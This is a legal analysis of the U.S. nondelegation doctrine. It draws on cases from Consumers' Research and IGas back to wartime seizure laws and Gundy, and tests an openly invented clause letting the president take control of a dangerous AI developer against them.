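Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined Kagan's opinion and wrote separately. He did not think anyone could write a definitive guide to applying the test, but he emphasized several points. The most basic was the sliding scale, which he noted both Kagan and Gorsuch accept. Another was that the doctrine has a smaller role in national security and foreign affairs. Drawing on older opinions, he added that courts should judge a delegation by common sense and the practical needs of government. This could help a president facing a fast-moving danger from an AI system, but it does less to explain why Congress could not list the orders it was willing to allow.

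He also argued that two other developments have eased the worry about broad delegations by keeping the executive closer to what Congress wrote. In 2024, the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The major questions doctrine also requires clear statutory words.

Now that *Chevron* deference has ended, judges would decide for themselves what "take control" and "endangers" mean in the sample clause. They could, for example, refuse to let the president stretch "take control" into a forced sale of the company's shares. But they cannot use interpretation to add limits that have no basis in the text. Gorsuch raised this objection, writing that when Congress gives away its power "clearly and unmistakably", no rule of interpretation can stop it, and only the nondelegation doctrine remains. The sample clause is short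 and vague, but it clearly lets the president direct a developer's operations.

Kavanaugh raised a separate concern about independent agencies, whose leaders the president could not fire at will. He suggested that the Court either let the president fire them or hold delegations to such agencies to a stricter standard. A year later, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 29, 2026), the Court took the first option. It let President Trump dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without the reasons Congress had required, and overruled the 1935 precedent that had protected such officials, according to Reason's *Here are some ways SCOTUS can constrain federal agencies* (2026). As a result, Congress would probably need to give about the same guidance whether it granted a takeover power to the president or to a new AI commission.

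Gorsuch told his colleagues that the Court has "no shortage of tools" for enforcing the separation of powers and that the "only real question" is whether the justices will use them. *Reason* counts the nondelegation doctrine among those tools.

### How a lower court used the decision

Commentators mostly took *Consumers' Research* as a defeat for the nondelegation doctrine. A Harvard Law Review comment, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), opens with "another bad year for nondelegation", and The Regulatory Review's *Constitutional Continuity in a Time of Change* calls the doctrine "quiescent for now". Lower courts have since had to apply the ruling, including the Sixth Circuit in December 2025, in a case about a private horse-racing authority (summarized in State Bar of Michigan's *State of OK v. United States*, 2026). A case about refrigerants is more relevant to government control of an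 industry.

Hydrofluorocarbons are gases that cool refrigerators and air conditioners and also warm the planet. In 2020, Congress set a declining cap on their production and consumption and wrote the formulas for the starting level. The cap fell from 90 percent of that level to 60 percent in 2024 and will reach 15 percent in 2036. Companies need allowances to make or import the gases. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to run an allocation program "in accordance with this section" but did not say how to divide the allowances among companies. The EPA gave each company a share based on its three best years between 2011 and 2019.

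Choice Refrigerants, a small business that recycles and blends the gases, argued that Congress had given the EPA no principle for dividing the allowances among companies. A panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, disagreed. In *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Florence Pan (2025) inferred the principle from the statute's purpose and history. Congress wanted existing companies to cut back, so their past output was a natural basis for dividing the allowances. Congress had also modeled the program on two earlier phaseouts of refrigerants, in which the EPA had divided allowances by market share, so Pan concluded that Congress expected the EPA to do so again.

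Pan cited *Consumers' Research* for the rule that context can supply a principle, and for the sliding scale. She called dividing the allowances a "technical issue" that needed little guidance. Choice Refrigerants objected in its *Petition for Rehearing en Banc or Panel Rehearing* (2025) that this could not be true of a decision allocating shares of a multibillion-dollar industry. The objection has force, since the choice of formula could make one company rich and shut another out. But Pan was apparently considering how much Congress had left the EPA to decide, not how much the market was worth. Congress had already decided how much of the gases the country could use and when, so the EPA was dividing a quantity it could not increase.

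The full D.C. Circuit refused to rehear the case on September 30, 2025, according to Climate Case Chart's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA*. Choice Refrigerants (2026) then petitioned the Supreme Court, asking the justices to reconsider the intelligible-principle test if they thought the statute passed it. In its later reply brief, the company objected that the D.C. Circuit had written in a principle that Congress omitted and that the EPA itself did not see. The justices declined to take the case on June 22, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power* (2026). They gave no reasons, as Clark (2026) reported in *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*. Such a refusal does not endorse the ruling below, but the justices did pass up a chance to tighten the test. The president of the legal group that represented the company said in a statement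 that the current doctrine is "broken, possibly beyond repair" (Clark, 2026).

### What a takeover statute needs

Kagan's and Pan's reasoning suggests what a takeover statute should contain, though neither offered a checklist. The statute should state a purpose, which corresponds to the "general policy." It should also set "boundaries" by saying which companies the executive may reach, what must happen first, what the executive may order, and when its power ends. Each part has to be definite enough for a court to recognize a violation. The last column of the table gives examples of firmer wording, which are invented, as is the clause itself.

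| Part of the statute | What the sample clause provides | A firmer version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | National security, by implication | Preventing attacks on power, water and hospital systems |
| Covered firms | Any "developer" with an AI system | Companies that train models above a stated size |
| Trigger | The president finds that the system "endangers national security" | The president finds, from test results, that the model can carry out such an attack |
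| Control powers | "Take control" and "direct its operations" | Suspend access to the model, halt its training, secure its weights |
| Limits | None | No measure broader than necessary, and an end once the danger has passed |

The clause's purpose, which looks like its strongest part, doesn't settle whether Congress wants a dangerous system stopped or used. A president worried about national security might want to lock a powerful model away so that nobody can use it, or might want the military to have it and order the developer to train a stronger one. The clause allows both, though the orders would be nearly opposite. In the phone case, Kagan could say that Congress wanted to bring services most Americans already had to those who lacked them. Congress's goal in the sample clause is hard to state as clearly.

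Who the clause covers affects how much guidance the other parts need. "Developer" could include a university laboratory or a bank that builds its own fraud-detection software. If Congress limited the clause to a few frontier developers, the government could argue that the power was narrow. Pan relied on an earlier decision that allowed considerable discretion over a particular subject in a particular industry. But the government's argument would not be conclusive, because the power over each firm would still extend to everything it does. And when a handful of firms train the most capable models, taking over all of them amounts to running that part of the industry.

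The control powers remain the weakest part. Congress could limit them by letting the president take only measures "necessary" to remove the danger. That word could work as "sufficient" did in the phone case, requiring the president to do enough and forbidding anything more. But Kagan's follow-up question would still apply, because a court would need to know what the measures are necessary for. If the danger is an attack that a particular model makes possible, a judge can see that suspending the model is relevant and that replacing the company's sales staff is not. If the danger is anything the president regards as a threat to national security, "necessary" has little effect. So a precise trigger can help limit the control powers, but only if Congress ties those powers to it.

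A court might make this connection even if Congress did not. After *Consumers' Research* and *IGas*, the most likely result of a challenge to the sample clause is probably a narrow reading, supported by Cardozo's method, that limits the president to removing the danger, rather than a ruling that voids the whole clause. The developer would then lose the constitutional argument but might still defeat an order that went further. This is a guess about how judges tend to rule, and it assumes that a court would find enough in thirty-odd words to support such a reading, whereas Kagan had a detailed statute to work with and Pan had a schedule of cuts and two earlier programs.

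The government could also borrow a more practical argument from *IGas*. Choice Refrigerants warned that the EPA might later abandon its market-share method. Pan declined to consider what the agency might do in future, and said companies could challenge a new method when it came. A developer that warned of absurd orders under the sample clause might get the same answer, particularly if the president had so far only ordered a dangerous model switched off. But Pan said this after finding a limit in the statute. Kagan took the hypothetical $5 trillion charge seriously when deciding whether "sufficient" imposed any limit. Pan also quoted the rule that an agency cannot cure an invalid delegation by choosing to use its power modestly, so the president's restraint would not substitute for guidance from Congress.

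Pan's use of the earlier refrigerant programs suggests an easier way to supply that guidance. Congress could write a takeover statute that cites an older law under which the government operated private companies and adopts its terms. The refrigerant statute expressly incorporated several provisions of its predecessor, and members of Congress had said they were copying it. The sample clause mentions no earlier law, so a court that looked to one for missing limits would first have to explain why Congress had it in mind.

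## Earlier statutes that let the government run private firms

Congress has authorized the government to take over private companies several times, so drafters have several older laws they could copy. A few of those laws were almost as open-ended as the sample clause. Courts upheld some of them against claims that Congress had given away its power, but nobody seems to have challenged others on that ground.

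### A conservator for a savings association

On May 20, 1946, federal officials appointed a conservator, or temporary manager, for the Long Beach Federal Savings and Loan Association in California without notice or a hearing. He took possession at once. The officials said the existing managers were unfit and were running the association unlawfully and unsafely. Shareholders sued, and a special three-judge court removed the conservator. The court relied on the two 1935 decisions and held that Congress had delegated legislative power without adequate standards.

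Section 5(d) of the Home Owners' Loan Act of 1933 gave a federal board "full power" to make rules for reorganizing, merging or liquidating federal savings associations, including the power to appoint a conservator "to take charge of the affairs" of one. Congress did not specify what had to go wrong before the board could appoint a conservator, whereas the sample clause at least names a danger.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld Section 5(d) in *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947). Justice Jackson, who later wrote the best-known opinion in the steel seizure case, conceded that explicit standards might have been desirable. But the federal government had created, insured and aided these associations. Section 5(d) was not a criminal law, and it dealt with one type of business, whose problems were "as old as banking enterprise". Supervisors in many states had long appointed conservators and receivers under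 settled practices, and courts had plenty of precedents on how managers should run a company. In the 1935 cases, by contrast, Congress had let the executive create crimes where no settled law or custom existed. Jackson wrote that discretion of the kind he was approving might not be allowable for the "creation of new crimes in uncharted fields".

The board had filled the gap in the statute with regulations listing ten grounds for appointing a conservator, including insolvency, unsafe management and a refusal to let examiners see the books. The order of appointment had to state which ground applied, and the association then had fourteen days to demand a hearing. Jackson called the ten grounds usual in banking law and thought they were explicit enough, "against the background of custom", for a court to review. The charges against the Long Beach managers were also of the usual kind, including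 an allegation that a director had unlawfully removed a $50,000 cashier's check during an examination.

This part of the opinion conflicts with the rule courts now follow, which Judge Pan quoted in the refrigerant case, that an agency cannot cure an invalid delegation by limiting itself. The board's adoption of the ten grounds would not by itself make section 5(d) valid today. The better argument is that Congress can leave the grounds unstated when people in the field already know what they are. Justice Gorsuch accepts "just and reasonable" as a standard for monopoly prices for a similar reason.

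Jackson's second reason for ruling against the shareholders was estoppel. The association had obtained its charter under the 1933 act, and the charter made it subject to the act. He held that the association could not keep the charter's benefits while attacking one of its conditions. AI developers hold no comparable federal charter. Congress could perhaps create one that gives frontier developers something they want if they accept a conservator in stated circumstances. A company that took the offer would have trouble objecting later.

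### Whether AI development is an uncharted field

A government lawyer defending the sample clause would start with Jackson's exact words. He was worried about new crimes, and the clause creates none. Like section 5(d), it covers a single type of business. Judges also know a good deal about receivers and how managers should look after a company's property, and they could apply much of that knowledge to model weights as well as mortgages. In 1918, Congress let the president take over radio systems along with the telephone network, even though radio was still a young technology.

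The developer has the stronger argument, at least on the trigger. In banking, Congress left open when officials should step in, and settled practice answered that question. A supervisor unsure whether an association's condition justified a conservator could look at what other supervisors had done. No similar practice shows how dangerous an AI model must be before the government replaces the people in charge of the company. Bank conservators also mostly dealt with mismanagement, such as missing money or false records. A solvent, honest and well-run AI company could fall under the sample clause only because its model was too capable, and precedents about bad managers would not help a judge decide whether the president was right.

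The control powers are harder to judge. Under the board's regulations, a conservator's job was "to conserve the assets of the association" until officials decided what to do with it. Locking up a model's weights and suspending access to it is fairly close to that job, but ordering the company's researchers to train a stronger model for the army is nothing like it. AI development therefore looks reasonably well charted for a conservator who preserves assets but not for one who directs research, and the sample clause allows both.

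Practice could develop if Congress first required developers to admit inspectors, and officials then spent several years working out how to respond to different test results. Congress could draw on that record in a later takeover statute, much as it drew on the experience of state bank supervisors in the 1933 act. It would have much less to draw on if it passed a statute in a hurry after an accident.

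### Price controls and war profits

Government lawyers could also cite the Emergency Price Control Act of 1942, in which Congress let a Price Administrator set maximum prices across the economy rather than in one industry. He could act when prices "have risen or threaten to rise" in a way that conflicted with the act's purposes, and the prices he set had to be ones that "in his judgment will be generally fair and equitable". In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the convictions, won in Massachusetts, of sellers who had charged more than the maximum for wholesale beef. A broad delegation can therefore survive even when breaking the resulting rules is a crime.

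The phrase "fair and equitable" gives little guidance by itself, but Chief Justice Stone, who had joined Cardozo's opinion in *Schechter*, found more precise guidance elsewhere in the act. Congress had stated its aim, preventing wartime inflation, and had listed the harms it feared, including profiteering, hoarding and hardship for people on fixed incomes. It had also chosen the method, maximum prices, whereas the Recovery Act had left the contents of the industry codes undefined. The administrator had to consider the prices of early October 1941, as far as practicable, and adjust them for general changes in costs and profits. He also had to issue a statement of his reasons with each regulation. Congress set the act to expire on June 30, 1943, and later extended it by a year.

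Stone wrote that a court could intervene only if the standards were so lacking that nobody could tell whether the administrator had obeyed Congress. The base period and the statement of reasons let a judge check whether he had. The statement for beef, for example, showed that the new maximums were slightly above the prices of late March 1942 and close to those of mid-September. If the administrator had halved the price of beef without explanation, a court could have seen that something was wrong. The Supreme Court relied on *Yakus* when it upheld the act's rent controls in *Bowles v. Willingham* (1944).

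The price act did not require anyone to sell, as Stone noted when he discussed due process. A meat company that disliked the maximum price could stop selling beef and still run its own affairs, whereas a developer taken over under the sample clause would have no such choice.

Congress wrote even less in the wartime Renegotiation Act. If a department's secretary thought that the profits on a war contract might be excessive, he had to make the contractor renegotiate the price. The act at first had no formula for deciding what was excessive. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lichter v. United States* (1948), the justices upheld the recovery of "excessive profits" from subcontractors, even on contracts that predated the act, provided the final payment had not yet gone out. They found enough guidance in the act's purpose and the circumstances in which Congress passed it. (Congress later added a list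 of factors to consider.)

The act's narrow subject also helped, because the act covered only the money that companies made from war contracts. A secretary who recovered excessive profits did not gain the power to decide what else the company made or whom it employed. *Lichter* is therefore good authority for leaving one vague word in a takeover statute if the rest of the power is narrowly defined, but much weaker support for a statute that is vague throughout.

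### The wage and price freeze of 1971

The Economic Stabilization Act of 1970 went further, letting the president issue whatever orders he thought appropriate "to stabilize prices, rents, wages and salaries". It included no statement of purposes like the one in the 1942 law and did not require the president to declare an emergency. Richard Nixon's administration had not wanted the power, but on August 15, 1971, he used it to freeze wages and prices for 90 days. The freeze blocked a 25-cent hourly raise that a meat cutters' union had negotiated for September.

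The union sued, calling the act a "blank check". In *Amalgamated Meat Cutters & Butcher Workmen v. Connally*, a three-judge trial court refused to block the freeze. Judge Leventhal (1971), writing for the court, found limits on the president's power in several places. The president could not push wages or prices below their levels of May 25, 1970. A 1971 amendment barred him from singling out an industry unless he found that its wages or prices had risen disproportionately. A House committee report also described the plan as a freeze of about three months to get "a handle on inflation".

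Leventhal put a lot of weight on history. Congress had authorized wage and price controls in 1942 and again in 1950, and he thought the practice and court rulings under those laws showed what Congress meant by "stabilize". That history did not bind Nixon, who was entitled to try a fresh approach, but it gave a court a starting point. The earlier programs had typically involved a general freeze with later exceptions for hardship.

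The act was also temporary. Congress first passed it for about six months, and in 1971 it refused the administration's request for a two-year extension. The government's lawyers relied heavily on the act's short life. Leventhal agreed that it mattered but did not think it was enough, because Congress cannot hand over unlimited authority over wages and prices even for eight or nine months. He therefore read the act as requiring broad fairness once the freeze ended, partly because of a provision on removing "gross inequities". He also held that officials would have to develop standards for later controls and follow them.

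A skeptic could say that Leventhal wrote a good part of the statute himself. The duty to develop standards looks like the self-imposed limits that courts no longer count, although he would have answered that the duty was implicit in the act and so came from Congress. His ruling came from a trial court, so other courts do not have to follow it.

Even if other judges accept all of Leventhal's reasoning, it does not easily apply to the sample clause. Congress had run two large price-control programs in the previous thirty years, but it has never run a similar program for AI developers. Leventhal also said that the 1970 act would have been more vulnerable without the amendment limiting the president's power to single out industries. A president who freezes everyone's wages has to answer to nearly every voter, but the sample clause lets the president choose one company and leave its competitors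 alone.

### Railroads, telephones and war plants

The sample clause most resembles the laws that Congress passed for the two world wars:

| Law | When the president could act | What the president could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1916, railroads | In time of war | Take over any transport system and use it for troops, war material and other needs of the emergency |
| 1918, telephone and telegraph | During the war, whenever he deemed it necessary for national security or defense | Supervise or take over any system and operate it as "may be needful or desirable" |
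| 1940, plants | When a company refused a government order for war materials | Take possession of the plant and operate it |
| 1943, plants | When he found that a labor dispute had interrupted work, that this would unduly hamper the war effort, and that seizure was necessary | Take and operate any plant or mine equipped to produce things useful to the war |

The 1918 law, a joint resolution of Congress, is the best precedent for defenders of the clause. Six days after Congress adopted it, President Woodrow Wilson took over every telephone and telegraph system in the country. He put them under the Postmaster General, who could work through the existing managers. When the Postmaster General set new rates, South Dakota sued its telephone companies to stop them from charging those rates. The state argued, among other things, that Congress could not give the president legislative power over future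 rates.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), Chief Justice Edward White decided in two sentences that Congress could confer this authority. He reasoned that the war power was complete, which answered the state's objections. He also refused to consider whether conditions in 1918 had justified the takeover, because that was up to the president. Kansas had made the delegation argument more sharply, complaining that Congress had not fixed "any standard by which the President should fix or regulate such rates". In *Kansas v. Burleson* (1919), decided the same day, White dismissed that suit on the basis of the South Dakota ruling and did not discuss standards. His opinion on the seized railroads, *Northern Pac. Ry. Co. v. State of North Dakota* (1919), was also about who could set the rates.

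In the telephone case, the Supreme Court rejected a delegation challenge to a takeover law. Stone cited that case in *Yakus* as upholding a power to take and operate telegraph lines "whenever deemed necessary for the national security or defense". That wording is almost the same as the trigger in the sample clause.

The precedent is still weaker than it sounds. White wrote nine years before the Court adopted the intelligible-principle test and sixteen years before *Panama Refining* and *Schechter*, and he gave almost no reasons. The states were disputing rates, and the telephone companies had signed contracts that fixed their compensation, so the Court did not have an unwilling owner before it. The power was also tied to a war that Congress had declared, and it had to end when the president proclaimed that ratifications of the peace treaty had been exchanged.

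We can learn even less about delegation from the cases on the plant-seizure laws. The government seized companies in labor disputes more than four dozen times during the Second World War, according to an article quoted by the consulting firm WestExec. One was Ken-Rad, a Kentucky maker of radio tubes that had refused to carry out a wage order from the National War Labor Board. In *Ken-Rad Tube & Lamp Corp., Owensboro, Ky. v. Badeau* (1944), Judge Swinford upheld the seizure because the president had not acted arbitrarily. He also noted that nobody claimed the 1943 act was unconstitutional.

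The most famous seizure involved Montgomery Ward, a department store and mail-order company. Lawfare recounts that its chairman, Sewell Avery, had refused to renew a union contract or obey the War Labor Board. In *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co.* (1945), trial judge Sullivan called the act constitutional in a single sentence, without discussing delegation. But he ruled against the government because Congress had authorized the seizure of plants equipped for "manufacture, production, or mining", and Ward's stores only sold goods.

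An appeals court reversed that decision by two votes to one. Judge Evans (1945) held that "production" included distribution, and added that children who gathered waste paper were also engaged in production. Ward did not raise a delegation argument in the appeal. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case in November 1945, but the government had already returned the properties, so the justices set the ruling aside because the case was moot.

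These cases therefore do not show that the 1943 act contained enough guidance. They may show that companies saw little hope in arguing otherwise, since the act required three findings and set a deadline for returning the plant. But Evans's reading of "production" warns anyone writing a takeover statute that a judge may stretch even a fairly specific word in wartime, and "developer" in the sample clause is not specific.

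### What would carry over to AI

Under most of these laws, judges could compare the government's actions with an earlier state of affairs. The price administrator started from the prices of October 1941, and Nixon could not set wages and prices below their May 1970 levels. Under the 1943 act, the government had to return a plant within sixty days after the plant regained its pre-seizure productive efficiency. A conservator preserved an association's assets. The telephone law had no such baseline for rates, but people at least understood what running a telephone system involved. Congress could leave many daily decisions to officials because their main task was to keep a known business running or to hold prices and wages near earlier levels.

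A takeover of an AI developer would fit this pattern if Congress wanted the president to keep a dangerous situation from getting worse. An order to suspend a model, secure its weights or stop further training preserves what exists, and a judge could tell whether the president had gone beyond that. But authority to "direct its operations" also covers building a new kind of system. The company's past operations would be little help in deciding what that system should be, and no regulator has an established practice for deciding it. Congress itself will have to describe the goal if it wants the president to have that power.

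The required findings and reasons are easier to copy because they do not depend on an industry's history. Using the 1943 act as a template, Congress could require the president to find, after an investigation, that an AI model can carry out a specified kind of attack, that its developer has not removed the danger, and that taking control is necessary to remove it. A duty to issue reasons, as in the price act, would let a court see whether the president had addressed each point. Putting that duty in the statute would avoid the weakness of the savings board's self-imposed rules.

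Time limits would need more thought. A factory's output is measurable, so a court could work out when the sixty days began. It would have more trouble deciding when a model had stopped being dangerous, especially if copies of its weights might exist elsewhere. Congress could instead end each takeover on a fixed date unless it voted to continue, much as it kept the 1970 act in force for only short periods at a time. The telephone resolution did not need a calendar date because the peace treaty would end the government's control, but Congress would have to set one for a peacetime takeover.

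## The stricter test proposed in Gundy

Several justices think the intelligible-principle test lets Congress give away too much power. Justice Gorsuch described a stricter test in his dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), a U.S. Supreme Court criminal case about sex offender registration. No majority has adopted it, but it matters to anyone drafting a takeover statute meant to last.

### One sentence for half a million people

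In the Sex Offender Registration and Notification Act of 2006, Congress required people convicted of sex offenses to give their names, addresses and other details to the states where they live, work or study. Anyone required to register who then travels across state lines and knowingly fails to register can go to prison for up to ten years. Congress wrote more than twenty pages of rules for future offenders but only one sentence for the roughly half a million people who already had convictions. That sentence gave the attorney general authority to "specify the applicability" of the requirements to them and to make rules for registering them.

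Herman Gundy was one of those people. He had pleaded guilty in 2005 to sexually assaulting a minor, and after his release he moved to New York and never registered. A federal court convicted him for that. He argued that Congress had let the attorney general decide whether people like him had to register at all, and that Congress should have made that decision itself.

Justice Kagan, writing for four of the eight justices who took part, agreed that a power that broad would raise a nondelegation question, but she thought Congress had granted a much smaller one. She read the law to require the attorney general to register the earlier offenders as soon as "feasible", with delay allowed only to sort out practical problems. The provision does not contain the word "feasible". Kagan relied on a 2012 decision about the same law and on the rest of the act, in which Congress had announced a "comprehensive"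 national system and defined a sex offender as someone who "was convicted", in the past tense. Members had also worried about 100,000 offenders missing from the state registries. She called the attorney general's power "distinctly small-bore" and easily upheld it.

Justice Kagan wrote for a plurality, so her opinion gives the winning side's reasons but did not have the support of a majority of the justices. Justice Alito supplied the fifth vote but did not adopt her reading. He wrote that he would support rethinking the Court's approach if a majority were willing, but that until then it would be "freakish" to single out this law. Justice Kavanaugh took no part because he had not yet joined the Court when the case was argued (American Constitution Society, 2019). Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas joined Justice Gorsuch's dissent.

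### Gorsuch's argument

Gorsuch thinks the framers understood legislative power as the power to adopt generally applicable rules for the future conduct of private persons. The Constitution gives that power to Congress alone and makes it hard to use, since a bill must pass two differently elected houses and then either win the president's approval or survive a veto. Gorsuch thinks the framers made lawmaking hard on purpose, to give minorities a say, keep the law fairly stable and let voters see whom to blame. A single official who could write the rules would bypass that process, so in his view Congress may not hand the power over. He wants courts to enforce this limit because members of Congress have good reasons to pass hard problems to someone else.

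The harder step is to separate legislative power from everything else the government does. Gorsuch concedes that James Madison could not draw the line exactly. He finds three kinds of work that Congress may leave to others:

- **Details.** Once Congress has made the policy decisions about private conduct, officials may fill in the details, including important ones. His examples range from the design of tax stamps for margarine to rules for the use of public forests.
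- **Facts.** Congress may write a rule and make its application depend on a fact that the executive finds. Congress approved the Brooklyn Bridge, for instance, on condition that the secretary of war found it would not interfere with navigation.
- **Duties that are not legislative.** Congress may give the president wide discretion over matters already within the president's own constitutional powers, including much of foreign affairs.

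Gorsuch presents this as the original meaning of the intelligible-principle test. He argues that in 1928 Chief Justice Taft was only summing up the older rules, and that lawyers began treating his phrase as a separate, looser test in the late 1940s. To restore the older meaning, Gorsuch would ask whether a statute limits the executive to finding facts, and whether it names the facts to consider and the criteria for judging them. Above all, he would ask whether Congress made the policy judgments.

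Gorsuch concluded that the registration law failed every part of the test. The attorney general could apply all, some or none of the requirements to earlier offenders, and could change his mind later. Gorsuch contrasted it with a drug law that the Court upheld in *Touby v. United States* (1991). Under that law, the attorney general had to consider the pattern and extent of a drug's abuse and the risk to public health, and could temporarily ban the drug only if this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". Gorsuch suggested that Congress could have used that phrase in 2006, by requiring all earlier offenders to register and letting the attorney general exempt those who posed no such hazard.

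### The sample clause in each category

A government lawyer might object that Gorsuch's categories don't apply. He defines legislation as making generally applicable rules, and an order to one company isn't one, so a takeover might not be legislation. The objection is serious, and his dissent doesn't deal with the seizure of a single firm. The best reply is that an official can execute a law only if one exists, so somebody has to decide what a dangerous developer must do. If Congress hasn't decided, the president makes the rule and applies it in the same order, and Gorsuch's main fear is of one person holding both powers.

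The sample clause does not fit well in the category of details. In the forest law, Congress said the rules were meant to protect the forests from "destruction" and "depredations". The sample clause leaves open whether the government should lock a dangerous model away or use it for the army, a choice too important to count as a detail. The forest law also dealt with public property, while a developer's servers and weights are private.

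The clause fits somewhat better as fact-finding. "Endangers national security" requires a judgment about acceptable risk, but so does "imminent hazard to the public safety", which Gorsuch recommended. He might accept "endangers national security", though it is vaguer, if Congress had listed what the president must consider, as it did for drugs. The clause has no such list, so a president could rely on a test result, a foreign rumor or personal feeling.

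The government would probably rely most on the remaining category, because protecting the country is partly the president's own job. But Truman made much the same argument in *Youngstown* in 1952, during a war, and the Court still held that he could not run the steel mills on his own authority. A court that took that decision seriously would hesitate to treat managing an American software company as a power the president already has.

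### A trigger that is a stated fact

Suppose Congress kept the control powers and rewrote only the trigger:

> When the President finds from test results that a developer's AI system can shut down a regional power grid without human help, the President may take control of the developer and direct its operations.

This is an improvement because Congress has decided which danger matters, and the president has to find out whether it exists. Engineers may disagree about the test, and "regional" needs a definition, but a judge could see what the president was supposed to look for. This at least partly answers Gorsuch's questions about facts and criteria.

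The new clause could still fail Justice Gorsuch's test because the words after the comma let the president write the rule. In Gorsuch's account, Congress first prescribes a rule for private conduct and then lets the rule depend on a fact. Once the secretary of war had made his finding, the bridge was lawful and he had nothing further to decide about its status. Once the attorney general had made his, the drug went on a list of prohibited substances. Under the new clause, a finding about the power grid would let the president choose what to order, which could be to withdraw the model, fire the chief executive or build a weapon.

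Congress could fix this by stating the consequence as well. It might require a developer whose system can shut down the grid to suspend access to the system and secure its weights, and authorize the president to take over the company's computers as far as needed to carry out those steps. Officials who made the finding would then be applying a rule that Congress wrote. They would still have to decide many things, such as how quickly access must end and who guards the servers, but Gorsuch could accept those as details.

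The word "may" is a smaller problem. It lets the president find the danger and do nothing, which fits poorly with the idea that the executive only determines facts. But the drug law also permitted a ban without requiring one, so this alone would probably not invalidate the statute.

### Saving a statute by shrinking it

In *Gundy*, as later in the phone case, Kagan saved a broad delegation by reading it narrowly. The best-known earlier example is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the benzene case. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tightened its limit on workers' exposure to benzene, an industrial chemical that causes cancer. Congress had told OSHA to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible", and OSHA did not think it first had to show that existing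 exposure was dangerous enough to justify a stricter rule.

The Court set the new limit aside. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2020), an advocacy group, the plurality held that the agency must first find that "a significant risk of material health impairment exists". Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the plurality opinion, preferred this reading partly because the government's reading would have given the agency a power so open-ended that it might be unconstitutional. Justice William Rehnquist agreed with the result but thought the feasibility provision was an invalid delegation. In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote for four dissenters that the plurality had ignored the statute's plain meaning. In *A Note on the Benzene Case*, Antonin Scalia complained that the decision was too divided to settle any general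 legal question.

Reading a statute narrowly can help either the government or its challengers. In *Gundy* the attorney general had already ordered all the earlier offenders to register, so the narrower power covered what he had done, and Gundy's conviction stood. In the benzene case the agency had gone beyond the narrower power, and the Court struck down its rule. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the secretary of state claimed broad discretion to refuse passports to communists. The Court cited *Panama Refining*, read the statute narrowly and ruled against him.

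A court that saved the sample clause in this way would therefore considerably reduce the president's power under it. The president would most likely lose the power to issue orders that do more than remove the danger, such as an order to train a stronger model for the military. Judges might also require a finding that the clause doesn't mention, for example that the risk is significant and that lesser measures have failed. A president who had not made that finding in time could lose control of the company even though the court upheld the statute. By then officials might have copied the model's weights, and a court order to return the offices would not restore the developer's exclusive control over them.

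To keep the statute from being struck down, government lawyers defending a takeover might have to disclaim some of the powers in its text. The government's lawyer did this in *Gundy*, accepting at argument that the attorney general could excuse earlier offenders only for reasons of feasibility. Gorsuch pointed out that in the 2012 case the government had told the Court that the law did not require the attorney general to act at all.

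Gorsuch objects to this technique. "Hopes and dreams are not laws," he wrote of Kagan's reliance on the act's statement of purpose, and in *Consumers' Research* he accused the majority of rewriting the phone statute to save it. His complaint is close to Marshall's in the benzene case, although Marshall would have upheld the broad statute as Congress wrote it and Gorsuch would strike such a statute down. Both have a point that these narrow readings depart from the text. "Feasible" was at least a plausible summary of what Congress wanted from a national registry, but a judge narrowing the sample clause would have no list of purposes to work from.

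### What the founding generation thought

Gorsuch's main reason for a stricter test is historical, and he loses it if the people who wrote and ratified the Constitution saw no limit on delegation. Mortenson and Bagley (2021) argue in *Delegation at the Founding* that the founders saw none. In the paper's account, executive power meant the power to carry out whatever Congress had enacted, so an official who made rules under a statute was executing the law, even if the rules also looked legislative. The paper also argues that Congress could delegate its power as widely as it liked, provided it could take the power back.

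Mortenson and Bagley's best evidence is the practice of early Congresses, which gave officials broad authority over patents, quarantines, embargoes and trade with Native Americans. In more than ten thousand pages of recorded debate from the first decade, they found that members hardly ever objected that Congress was delegating too much power, though they fought bitterly about other constitutional questions. The few objections could concern matters as modest as who should choose the routes of post roads.

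Ilan Wurman, in *Nondelegation at the Founding*, reads the record differently. He admits that it is messy, but finds explicit arguments against delegation in the debates over post roads, a proposed constitutional amendment and the Alien Friends Act, which let the president expel foreigners. The members who answered those arguments generally defended the particular bill and did not claim that Congress could delegate without limit. He also discounts the many British examples, because no written constitution bound Parliament. He concludes that Congress had to decide "important subjects" itself, and that people argued about which subjects were important. *Delegating or Divesting?* (Hamburger 2020) and *Nondelegation Misinformation* (Gordon 2020) also reject the claim that the founders accepted unlimited delegation.

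The federal tax on houses, land and slaves that Congress passed in 1798 is the evidence hardest for Gorsuch to explain. Nicholas Parrillo (2021) studied it in *A Critical Assessment of the Originalist Case Against Administrative Regulatory Power*. The tax applied to private property at home, so defenders of a strict doctrine can't explain it as a matter of foreign affairs or public benefits, as they can many other early delegations. Assessors had to value houses and land at what they were "worth in money". Federal boards in each state could then raise or lower the valuations of a whole district as seemed "just and equitable", which changed what its owners might owe.

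Wurman concedes that the 1798 tax is the strongest evidence for a weak nondelegation doctrine. But Congress had fixed the total at $2 million, divided it among the states and settled the most disputed question, whether to tax houses separately from land. He regards the value of a house as a fact, and the boards' power as a check on assessors who favored their neighbors. Gorsuch made a similar point in 2025, dismissing the tax as a precedent for the phone charge because Congress had capped the amount of the tax. Parrillo had already replied to the argument about facts that if revising the valuations of an entire district counts as fact-finding, Gorsuch's exception for facts must be very wide.

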